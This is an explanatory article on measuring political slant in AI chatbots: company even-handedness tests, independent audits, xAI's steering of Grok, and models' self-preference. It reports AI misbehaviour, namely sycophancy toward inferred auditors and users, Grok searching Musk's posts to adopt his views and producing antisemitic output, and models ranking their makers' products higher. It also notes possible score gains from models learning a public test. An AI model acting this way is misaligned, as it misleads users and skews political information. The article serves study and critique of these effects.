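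OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems find and choose the sources. That is a sensible way to isolate the model, but it leaves out much of what voters see. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models searched the web when answering 92% and 95% of more than 600 test questions about the midterms. If ChatGPT searches about as often, a test without search represents only a small share of its answers about a current election.

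### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's November 2025 test measures even-handedness, which means giving opposing political requests help of equal depth and quality. It compares a chatbot's answers to two requests for the same help, one from a left-leaning position and one from a right-leaning one, instead of grading each answer alone. The requests might be for essays on the two parties' healthcare policies. A chatbot would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

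The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description published with the data, explains that the tasks represent common ways of asking for help. They include arguing a position, writing a persuasive essay, weighing the evidence, telling a story and making a joke. Humour and fiction are useful because a model may balance its essays carefully and still mock only one party in its jokes.

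Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures: whether the two were even-handed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

| Model | Tested with its system prompt | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
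| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

With 1,350 pairs, chance can move a score near 95% by about one percentage point either way, so the order of the top four means little. The gap between them and Llama 4, Meta's model, is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5's 89% is harder to interpret because Anthropic tested it with no system prompt and little time to reason, while Claude had a system prompt that asks for balance in almost the same terms as the grader's criteria. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the result, but Gemini scored highest without one, so a model without a system prompt can still score well.

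Acknowledging opposing views more often isn't always better. It helps someone who asked whether a policy works, but a student who asked for one side of a debate may not want an essay full of counterarguments. A measure of even-handedness also has a weakness, since two equally thin answers would count as balanced, and so would two refusals. This is why Anthropic measures refusals separately.

The average also gives every topic the same weight. A model that was balanced on 140 topics and lopsided on the ten that people argue about most would still score 93%. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its test, along with the focus on American politics and the use of a single question and answer. A user can gradually push a model toward one side over a long conversation, and a test with one question can't detect that.

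### Later scores

Anthropic has kept reporting results as it releases new models. In April 2026, it reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, about the same as the year before. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, the company reported 99% for all three of its 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

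The Stochastic Parrot checked five of Anthropic's pages and found no number of pairs, named grader or margin of error for the October score of 99%. If the test used the same 1,350 pairs, that score would mean about 14 failures, down from about 81 for Sonnet 4.5. The site then wrote 36 pairs of its own and had models from other companies grade the answers. Alibaba's Qwen passed all 36 pairs for Sonnet 5.5 and 34 for Haiku 5.5, while Google's Gemini passed 35 for each. These results fit a score of 99%, but with so few pairs they also fit one in the low nineties.

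Part of the rise could come from models learning the test. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for much the same qualities that its grader scores, and the questions have been public since 2025. A score of 99% also leaves almost no room to measure further progress or to tell good models apart.

### Whether a company can grade itself

A company that writes the test, trains the model and supplies the grader can bias the result in its own favor at each step. An order on neutral AI in federal purchases had already given companies a commercial reason to appear politically balanced, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". The two companies' tests also give different impressions of the same model. GPT-5 did best in OpenAI's test, which compared it only with older OpenAI models, but came fifth of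 six in Anthropic's.

Anthropic defends its test by saying that anyone can check it. It published the questions and the grader's instructions, so rivals and critics can rerun the whole test with a different model as the grader. OpenAI's post includes only sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions. Publication has already led to a correction. Eleven days after its post appeared, Anthropic changed one of Sonnet 4.5's results, the share of answers that acknowledged opposing views, from 28% to 35%. Claude was the grader in Anthropic's test, but any bias it had toward its own answers was not strong enough to put it ahead of Gemini and Grok.

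Anthropic also had other models grade a sample of the answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. Much of the models' agreement could be chance, because most pairs passed. The six even-handedness scores average 89.5%, and two graders that each passed that share of pairs at random would agree 0.895² + 0.105², or 81%, of the time. The actual 92% is a little more than halfway from 81% to 100%, which is decent evidence that the two models applied similar, though not identical, standards.

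The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, such as an answer that said only that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which one side got a clearly better argument. Claude marked both kinds as failures. Claude's judgement seems better on these examples, but Llama 4's very low score depends partly on using that judgement rather than GPT-5's. Across the models, the two graders' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. With so few models, a single outlier like Llama 4 can change that number a lot.

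Agreement between graders doesn't rule out a shared slant. Claude and GPT-5 learned from much of the same public text, and if both treat one party's vocabulary as neutral, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. The lower agreement among people may even be an advantage, since a conservative and a liberal can honestly disagree about whether two essays are equally persuasive, and a panel with both would reveal that disagreement. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was working with three outside organisations, among them the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech, to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

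The self-grading objection is therefore fairly weak against the 2025 comparison of six models, which others can repeat, and stronger against the 99% and the 0.01%, for which readers have to rely on the company. Changing the grader also doesn't address the choice of what to test. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic accepts there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. Anthropic's own data on the midterms point to one gap in the testing. People were much more likely to ask Claude to help them choose in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, than in the big ones. Paired essays on healthcare are a poor guide to how a chatbot describes two candidates for county judge, when there may be only a few pages to read about them.

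## What outside tests of political slant find, and why they disagree

Independent researchers have also tested chatbots for political slant, and most find that the leading models lean left on American political questions. They disagree about how far each model leans, and sometimes about which leans the most.

### Answers in thirty words

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested six models for The Washington Post. Each model answered 30 political questions in no more than 30 words each, and Schaul marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

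The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a left-only share of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. With 30 questions, chance can move a score near 43% by about 18 percentage points either way, so the order of the last three could easily be due to chance. OpenAI and Google told the Post they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

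A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, suggests one reason. Its author got results close to the Post's under the same conditions, then removed the conditions one at a time:

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
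| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removed 11 of the 30 questions, including whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The system prompt also told models not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have led them to argue for one side, though the evidence for this was within the margin of error.

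Few people ask for 30-word answers, so the 80% is a poor estimate of what ChatGPT's users see. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time, and a word limit alone doesn't explain why a model would drop the right's arguments more often than the left's. The replication also found a leftward lean under the fairest conditions. GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of answers under those conditions, but when two newer models graded those answers more strictly, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

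### Readers from both parties as judges

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked members of the public to judge the models' slant. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics, making 180,126 judgements. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times as strong as that of Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

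When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people rated them as less slanted. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025, in which Grok came out as the most left-leaning and Gemini again as neutral. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest marks for quality to answers they saw as unslanted. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, on other matters.)

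The agreement between the parties is the best evidence here that the lean is more than a conservative complaint. But readers can judge only what an answer says, so a smooth answer may strike them as neutral even if it is false or leaves out an argument they have never heard. Hall accepts that what users think is neutral may not be correct.

### Phrases and quizzes

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four measures of 20 chatbot models:

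- whether a model's phrases were closer to those of Democrats in Congress ("gun violence") or Republicans ("balanced budget")
- whether its policy recommendations leaned left or right, as judged by a small OpenAI model
- how warmly it wrote about 290 public figures of the left and right
- how it scored on three political quizzes.

Rozado converted each of the four results into standard deviations from the average and took their mean. All 20 models leaned left, to varying degrees.

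A standardised score can rank models, but its zero point is the average of the models tested, which may itself be slanted. The phrase count has a similar problem. Its scores for 48 news outlets had a correlation of 0.80 with outside ratings, so it puts outlets in roughly the right order. Yet a model trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English.

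Rozado ranked two of Google's Gemini 1.5 models as the most biased of the 20 and an early version of xAI's Grok as the second least biased. A few months later, Westwood's raters, who judged partly different versions, rated xAI's models as more biased than Google's. Rozado says a different mix of measures might have changed his ranking.

Quizzes are the oldest method and probably the weakest. Researchers gave two quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier studies, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini refused to answer. Arya landed at the far right of Pew's scale, although half its answers in the Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments. Arya's results may differ because picking an opinion from a list is a different task from writing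 an argument, or because Gab changed the model between the two tests.

Quiz results also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. When the asker wasn't introduced, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican", but rose only to 85–93% when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat.

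Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already respond as if the usual tester were on the left. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time, even when the person had not introduced themselves. Part of the asymmetry is arithmetic, since a score that starts at 75% can rise by only 25 points. A model may also treat "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one. Even so, a single quiz score mixes the model's own lean with sycophancy.

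MIT researchers had seen a similar effect in the 2024 presidential campaign. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that they collected over 16 million answers and found that statements such as "I am a Democrat" swayed the models to varying degrees. The answers also shifted over time. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models linked Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". Those models are now out of date, but few other studies have followed an election day by day.

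### Elections with more than two parties

In Denmark, researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's election questionnaire and asked several models which party each voter should choose. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. When the models answered such questionnaires themselves, their answers placed them at the centre or left of it.

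The models neglected three right-of-centre parties but favoured Liberal Alliance, which is also on the right, so a single left–right score would have hidden much of the pattern. Some of the pattern may reflect factual error rather than slant, because the models relied on training data that was mostly in English. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats were both founded shortly before the 2022 election, yet the models favoured one and neglected the other.

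Giving the model good documents seems to help. In *Polistemics* (2026), models that relayed German parties' positions from supplied texts scored between 94% and 99% for every party. The scores differed more between parties when the texts lacked the answer. In the worst case, the Chinese model Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others.

Political slant also varies with the language of the question. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the political position of the models' "neutral" text as the choice of model did. A good score in English may therefore be a poor guide to a model's answers in Danish.

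### One answer on the death penalty, scored four ways

Westwood and colleagues asked each model whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that the country should abolish it, because the penalty gives people no second chance and ending it "promotes fairness". The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

The raters saw this answer as left-leaning. The other methods' published rules show how they would treat it, and what would change if the model added one sentence saying that supporters believe executions deter murder:

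| Method | Original answer | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five kinds of bias | Two faults: a personal opinion and one-sided coverage | The opinion remains a fault and the coverage improves |
| Paired prompts | No score without a second answer | No score without a second answer |
| The Post's coding | Left-leaning only | Both sides |
| Human raters | Left-leaning | Probably still left-leaning |

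The added sentence changes the Post's verdict completely, even though the answer still recommends abolition. This is how GPT-5.5 could give both sides in most of its answers in the replication and still usually favor the left.

A paired test would miss the slant for a different reason. It would compare a persuasive case for abolition with one for retention, each written on request. Alibaba's model would pass if it wrote both equally well, even though it argues for abolition when the user hasn't taken a side.

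### One model, several verdicts

Other researchers have tested the same versions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini as the Post. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise and criticise 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They measured whether the models framed both sides alike and how directly they helped. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of Christianity's harms but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam. Phan and colleagues also reran Anthropic's public test. The AI-testing firm Vetto had models talk with simulated users who pressed their political views.

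| Test | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The Post: only left-leaning arguments (lower is better) | 80% | 7% |
| Phan and colleagues: similar framing | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Phan and colleagues: direct help | 76.3% | 72.8% |
| Anthropic's pairs, rerun by Phan and colleagues | 90% | 91% |
| Vetto: conversations passed | 34% | 30% |

A huge gap in the Post's test almost disappears in the other tests. Gemini seems to give both sides very consistently when asked a neutral question, and the Post measured little else. That doesn't help much when a user asks for one side or keeps arguing. Gemini gave the most balanced answers in the Post's test but came last of five models in Vetto's. Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished in the same order in both. Vetto is a commercial tester, so its ranking needs independent replication.

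The same differences explain how a model can look neutral in its maker's test and slanted in someone else's. The maker usually tests the product as it intends people to use it, allowing a full answer and often using a system prompt to request balance, while outsiders often test the bare model. The grader matters as well. Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 on its own test, whereas Phan and colleagues got 90% using the public questions and GPT-5.5 as the grader.

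### Four ideas of neutrality

The tests also measure slant against different standards. The Post's coding treats neutrality as balance between the two parties, so a neutral answer on the death penalty presents both parties' arguments. This standard shifts whenever a party changes its position. Before Donald Trump, most Republicans willingly cited the evidence against tariffs, and a model that still cites it now looks left-leaning even though its answer is the same.

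Another target is the midpoint of public opinion. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT's values with the average American's and found a worrying mismatch. Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so by this standard a neutral chatbot would lean towards keeping it. This seems the weakest of the four targets for an information source, because someone who asks about the death penalty wants reasons, not a nudge towards the majority view. Phan and colleagues suggest aiming instead for what a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people, would recommend after deliberating.

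Agreement with evidence is a good target for factual questions, such as how often courts have convicted innocent people, but it cannot settle whether a murderer deserves to die. The remaining target is equal help, which suits a student who wants a debate speech for either side but gives no guidance when a question doesn't ask for one side's case. A developer can reasonably use different targets for different requests, as long as it states which one it is using.

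Some researchers think that no target can be fully met. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model cannot avoid taking some kind of position on a political topic, even by staying silent. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible. An even-handed answer about the electoral college, for instance, may still help whichever side was less well known. These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but some answers can still be more slanted than others, and an inexact test can still detect large differences.

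### False balance

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. It often comes from journalists' wish to be fair, and interest groups have exploited it to spread doubt. Critics argue that tests of slant reward false balance. When the Post asked chatbots about conquering territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying it could strengthen the economy, and the coding counted this as balance. In 2024, when asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, an earlier Gemini left the user to decide.

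Paired tests can have the same fault. One of Phan's pairs matches the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. A model loses points if its answers are harsher about Fuentes than about Piker, although the two men's records may justify the difference.

The charge explains part of the Post's result. In the replication without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 36 of 55 answers to fringe questions (65%), compared with 15 of 95 answers to the other questions (16%). The charge does not explain why GPT-5.5 also endorsed single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy in the Post's test, since facts alone can't settle either issue. Westwood and colleagues similarly reply that the topics in their own study mostly involved trade-offs between values, and that members of both parties saw slant.

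A better test would include questions on which the evidence is strong, some with answers that suit the left and others with answers that suit the right, such as economists' doubts about rent control. A model is slanted if it states the consensus plainly when the answer suits the left but calls the question "complex" when the answer suits the right, even if it scores well for balance.

### What would show that a correction worked

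A developer that claims to have reduced slant should compare the same model before and after the change, on more than one measure. Phan and colleagues did this with a small version of Qwen, which they trained on about 1,000 prompts to treat opposing topics alike. Its score for similar framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for direct help rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. They used one company's model to grade answers during training and another company's model to grade the results, so the improvement wasn't limited to the grader used in training.

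Anthropic's system prompt for even-handedness did less well on the same test. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's framing score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its score for direct help from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The developer should not see the questions before the test, because a model can learn a public test. An outside group could write new questions for each round and publish them afterwards so that others can check the work.

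Long conversations need separate tests because models often change position during them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 five-turn conversations, and models kept the same position throughout in only 31.5% of them. They typically started balanced and drifted towards the user's side. The drift may depend on the user's politics, since *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found models more receptive to left-leaning users. Törnberg and Schimmel found a larger shift for conservatives, but this doesn't contradict that finding, because they measured how far answers moved from a starting point on the left.

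Testers should also ask each question with web search off and then on to separate the model's slant from that of the pages it finds, since the two can differ. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes.

Finally, testers should have people from several political camps rate the answers, and report each camp's ratings separately. Model graders are cheaper but only roughly match human judgement. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between model graders' ratings of slant and those of three people from the researchers' own lab. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader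 that made the same error could make a balanced chatbot look slanted. Hall says that surveys as large as the Stanford and Dartmouth one cost too much to run regularly. A panel could instead rate a few hundred answers from each new model, which would be enough to show whether the automatic grader's errors favour one side.

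## How an owner's opinions and interests reach the answers

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner steering a chatbot, because Elon Musk has publicly complained about its political answers and promised to change them. Outside tests found left-leaning answers in OpenAI's and Google's models, but nothing suggests that either company wanted them.

An owner's opinions or interests can reach an answer in four ways. The company can write them into the system prompt. It can train them into the model by choosing the text the model learns from and the answers that raters reward. A model may also infer who made it and answer as that person or company would, without being told to. A government can set rules that companies must obey, or publish so much state media that some of it ends up in the training text of companies abroad.

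### Musk's complaints and Grok's instructions

Grok answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network, so many people notice when its answers change. In February 2025, users discovered that a new line in the system prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI, the Musk company that ran Grok before SpaceX took it over, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, a staff member added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea until xAI disabled the change. If the company's accounts are right, an employee with access to the prompt could change Grok's answers as easily as its owner could.

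In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix after it told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that in early July xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate.

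The New York Times then measured the effect of such changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its interface for businesses. Each time, they supplied a system prompt that xAI had previously used. This is a good design because it largely separates the effect of the instructions from everything else that changes on a live social network.

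Two of the examples below come from the Times' analysis, as The Decoder describes it. The example about Western civilisation comes from an exchange on X, after which Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to New England Public Media (2025).

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May: could not say "without neutral statistics" | 6 July: the left, judging by the number of incidents |
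| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | The next morning: low fertility rates |

Musk often warns about low birth rates, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). On that question, Grok's answer changed from one Musk called "idiotic" to one that seems to match his own view.

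By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the 41 answers to the right, especially those on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). At most about six answers stayed where they were, so the instructions had a large effect, but some of the changes were contrary to what Musk wanted.

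One likely reason is that the instructions described an attitude rather than specific positions. With a phrase like "politically incorrect", the model has to take the views from its training text, where people have applied the phrase to everything from doubts about a tax to praise of Hitler. Within days of the change in July, Grok praised Hitler as an effective leader, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. On 11 July it told Grok to rely more on its own analysis and less on second-hand reports, including the mainstream press. Four days later it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

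The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, about as neutral as those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Most of the slant on these questions therefore came from a few easily written sentences of instructions.

This kind of steering takes little effort but is imprecise. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok criticised Musk and his positions every day despite his wish to control it. An owner can change the answer to one known question overnight, but it is much harder to make a chatbot give the owner's opinion on thousands of questions that nobody has thought of yet. Each broad instruction also risks another embarrassment like the one in July.

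### Grok 4 looked up its owner's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 in the same week as the antisemitic posts, and users soon noticed something odd. When they asked it for an opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for what Musk had written. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt with a paid account. Asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told to answer in one word, Grok searched for posts "from:elonmusk" that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

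Other users found that Grok ran similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for one about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). When the news agency AFP asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok looked at polls and then at Musk's posts. It found no posts about the election, but noted that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". Grok did not cite Musk in most of AFP's tests, according to the agency's report, carried by SpaceDaily.

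The system prompt instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a contentious topic, and contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's explanation was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his opinions as a guide to its own. The effect of rewording the question fits this explanation. When asked "Who should one support?" instead of "Who do you support?", Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources and a table of arguments for and against.

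xAI gave much the same explanation. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4 by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. It had also searched the web when users asked for its surname, and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Willison quotes the line that xAI added to the prompt: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate instruction told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, as Willison also recorded. xAI called the behaviour wrong for a truth-seeking AI and said that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

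xAI's account is plausible, and it doesn't require anyone at the company to have intended the result. It is also convenient for xAI, and outsiders could not check how the company had trained the model, because it had not published the kind of technical report that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely release. But the behaviour resembles the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel found, except that Grok 4 adjusted to its owner's politics and not to the user's.

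A preference for the owner's opinions is harder to find when the model infers it than when it is written in the instructions. Anyone reading Grok's system prompt in July 2025 would have concluded that Grok was supposed to weigh all sides. People discovered that it was searching for Musk's opinions only because it displayed the searches. A model that had absorbed those opinions in training could have given the same one-word answer without any visible search.

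### Grok after 2025

Later evidence about Grok is mixed. In November 2025, it told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and had one of the greatest minds in history. Musk blamed manipulative questions from users. Earlier, *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a comparison by the AI-testing software firm Promptfoo, had found Grok 4 harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested. The flattery therefore doesn't seem to have been a stable trait across Grok's models, though it could have been a stable trait of a particular version.

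Grok's politics were also hard to predict. On the day of the November 2025 elections, users showed it sample ballots, and it recommended the Democrats in Virginia and a Democratic redistricting measure in California, according to PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025). PJ Media is a conservative site and relied mostly on screenshots, but the Stanford and Dartmouth survey and The Washington Post's test also found that Grok leaned left. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same text as other chatbots, or even from their answers. Gab says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave only left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones.

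Grok's owner now has a large commercial reason to care what businesses think of Grok. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) says that SpaceX paid $60 billion in August 2026 for Cursor, a maker of programming tools, and that Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff his AI company had "fallen behind". Companies that buy a model to write software have little use for opinions on immigration, and some would avoid a supplier with a record of antisemitic posts. One might therefore expect the version for businesses to become more neutral.

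The October 2026 test in which Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol usually named a candidate gives little support for that. The research team Convovo asked them about 479 American races for Congress and governor, and told them to choose one person without hedging. Both models could search the web, and each got every question three times. 林 worked out the totals from Convovo's published data:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
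|---|---|---|
| Answers in all | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Declined | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Larger party's share of major-party choices | 97.4% | 91.7% |

The test can't show that Musk finally got the chatbot he wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol was even more one-sided than Grok, and no owner is known to have asked for its choices, so a one-sided result is not in itself evidence of steering. This test also differed from the earlier ones, which covered policies, because it forced a choice between people.

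Two details make Grok's result harder to interpret. Convovo supplied no system prompt, but each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These might contain political instructions or just explain how to use the search tool. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok declined to choose all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43. The researchers changed both things at once, so it isn't clear whether the web pages or the missing names had led Grok to choose.

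Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the sources that five models used when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races. They found that Grok relied heavily on The New York Times, the kind of "legacy media" that Musk complained about. If Grok used similar sources in Convovo's test, its preference for Republicans came from its training or from the instructions that nobody outside the company can see, rather than from right-wing web pages.

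### Whether models recommend their makers' products

All chatbot owners want to sell their products, a much more common motive than wanting to change what a chatbot says about gender. A company could profit if its chatbot consistently favored the company's own models by a small amount that users would hardly notice. Dubash and Friedler (2026), of Haverford College, tested for this preference in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with the products' scores on standard tests.

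On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified, equivalent to moving the product up one place in every fifth list. OpenAI's models did this most. Test scores leave out price and ease of use, so a ranking can reasonably differ from them, but that alone would not explain why all three companies' models favoured their own company's products. The effect is small for any one user, but a place or two near the top of a list could be worth a lot to a company when millions of people ask.

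Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 72 experiments with eight models and about 41,000 queries. In the basic experiment, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and wrote one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word. A model with no preference would score 50%. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98% in favour of their own names.

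When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the interface for businesses, the preference disappeared. The website version began with an instruction telling the model it was ChatGPT, which the business version lacked. Without that instruction, GPT-4o had so little information about its identity that it answered "Claude 2.0" when asked which version of Claude it was. The researchers could therefore tell it that it was ChatGPT or a rival and see what changed.

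| GPT-4o's preference | No identity given | Told it was ChatGPT | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT over Gemini | 53% | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT over Claude | 51% | 91% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI over Google | not tested | 98% | 10% |
| OpenAI over Anthropic | not tested | 91% | 8% |
| Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | not tested | 38% | 9% |

The preference followed the name the model was given and extended to the company behind that name, but less fully to the company's chief executive. GPT-4o preferred Google's Pichai to OpenAI's Altman even when told it was ChatGPT, perhaps because the training text describes Pichai more favorably. When researchers told models they were "Kingo", a fictional AI, the models preferred Kingo and its fictional maker. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often pushed it toward the other name, so the effect did not come simply from mentioning a name.

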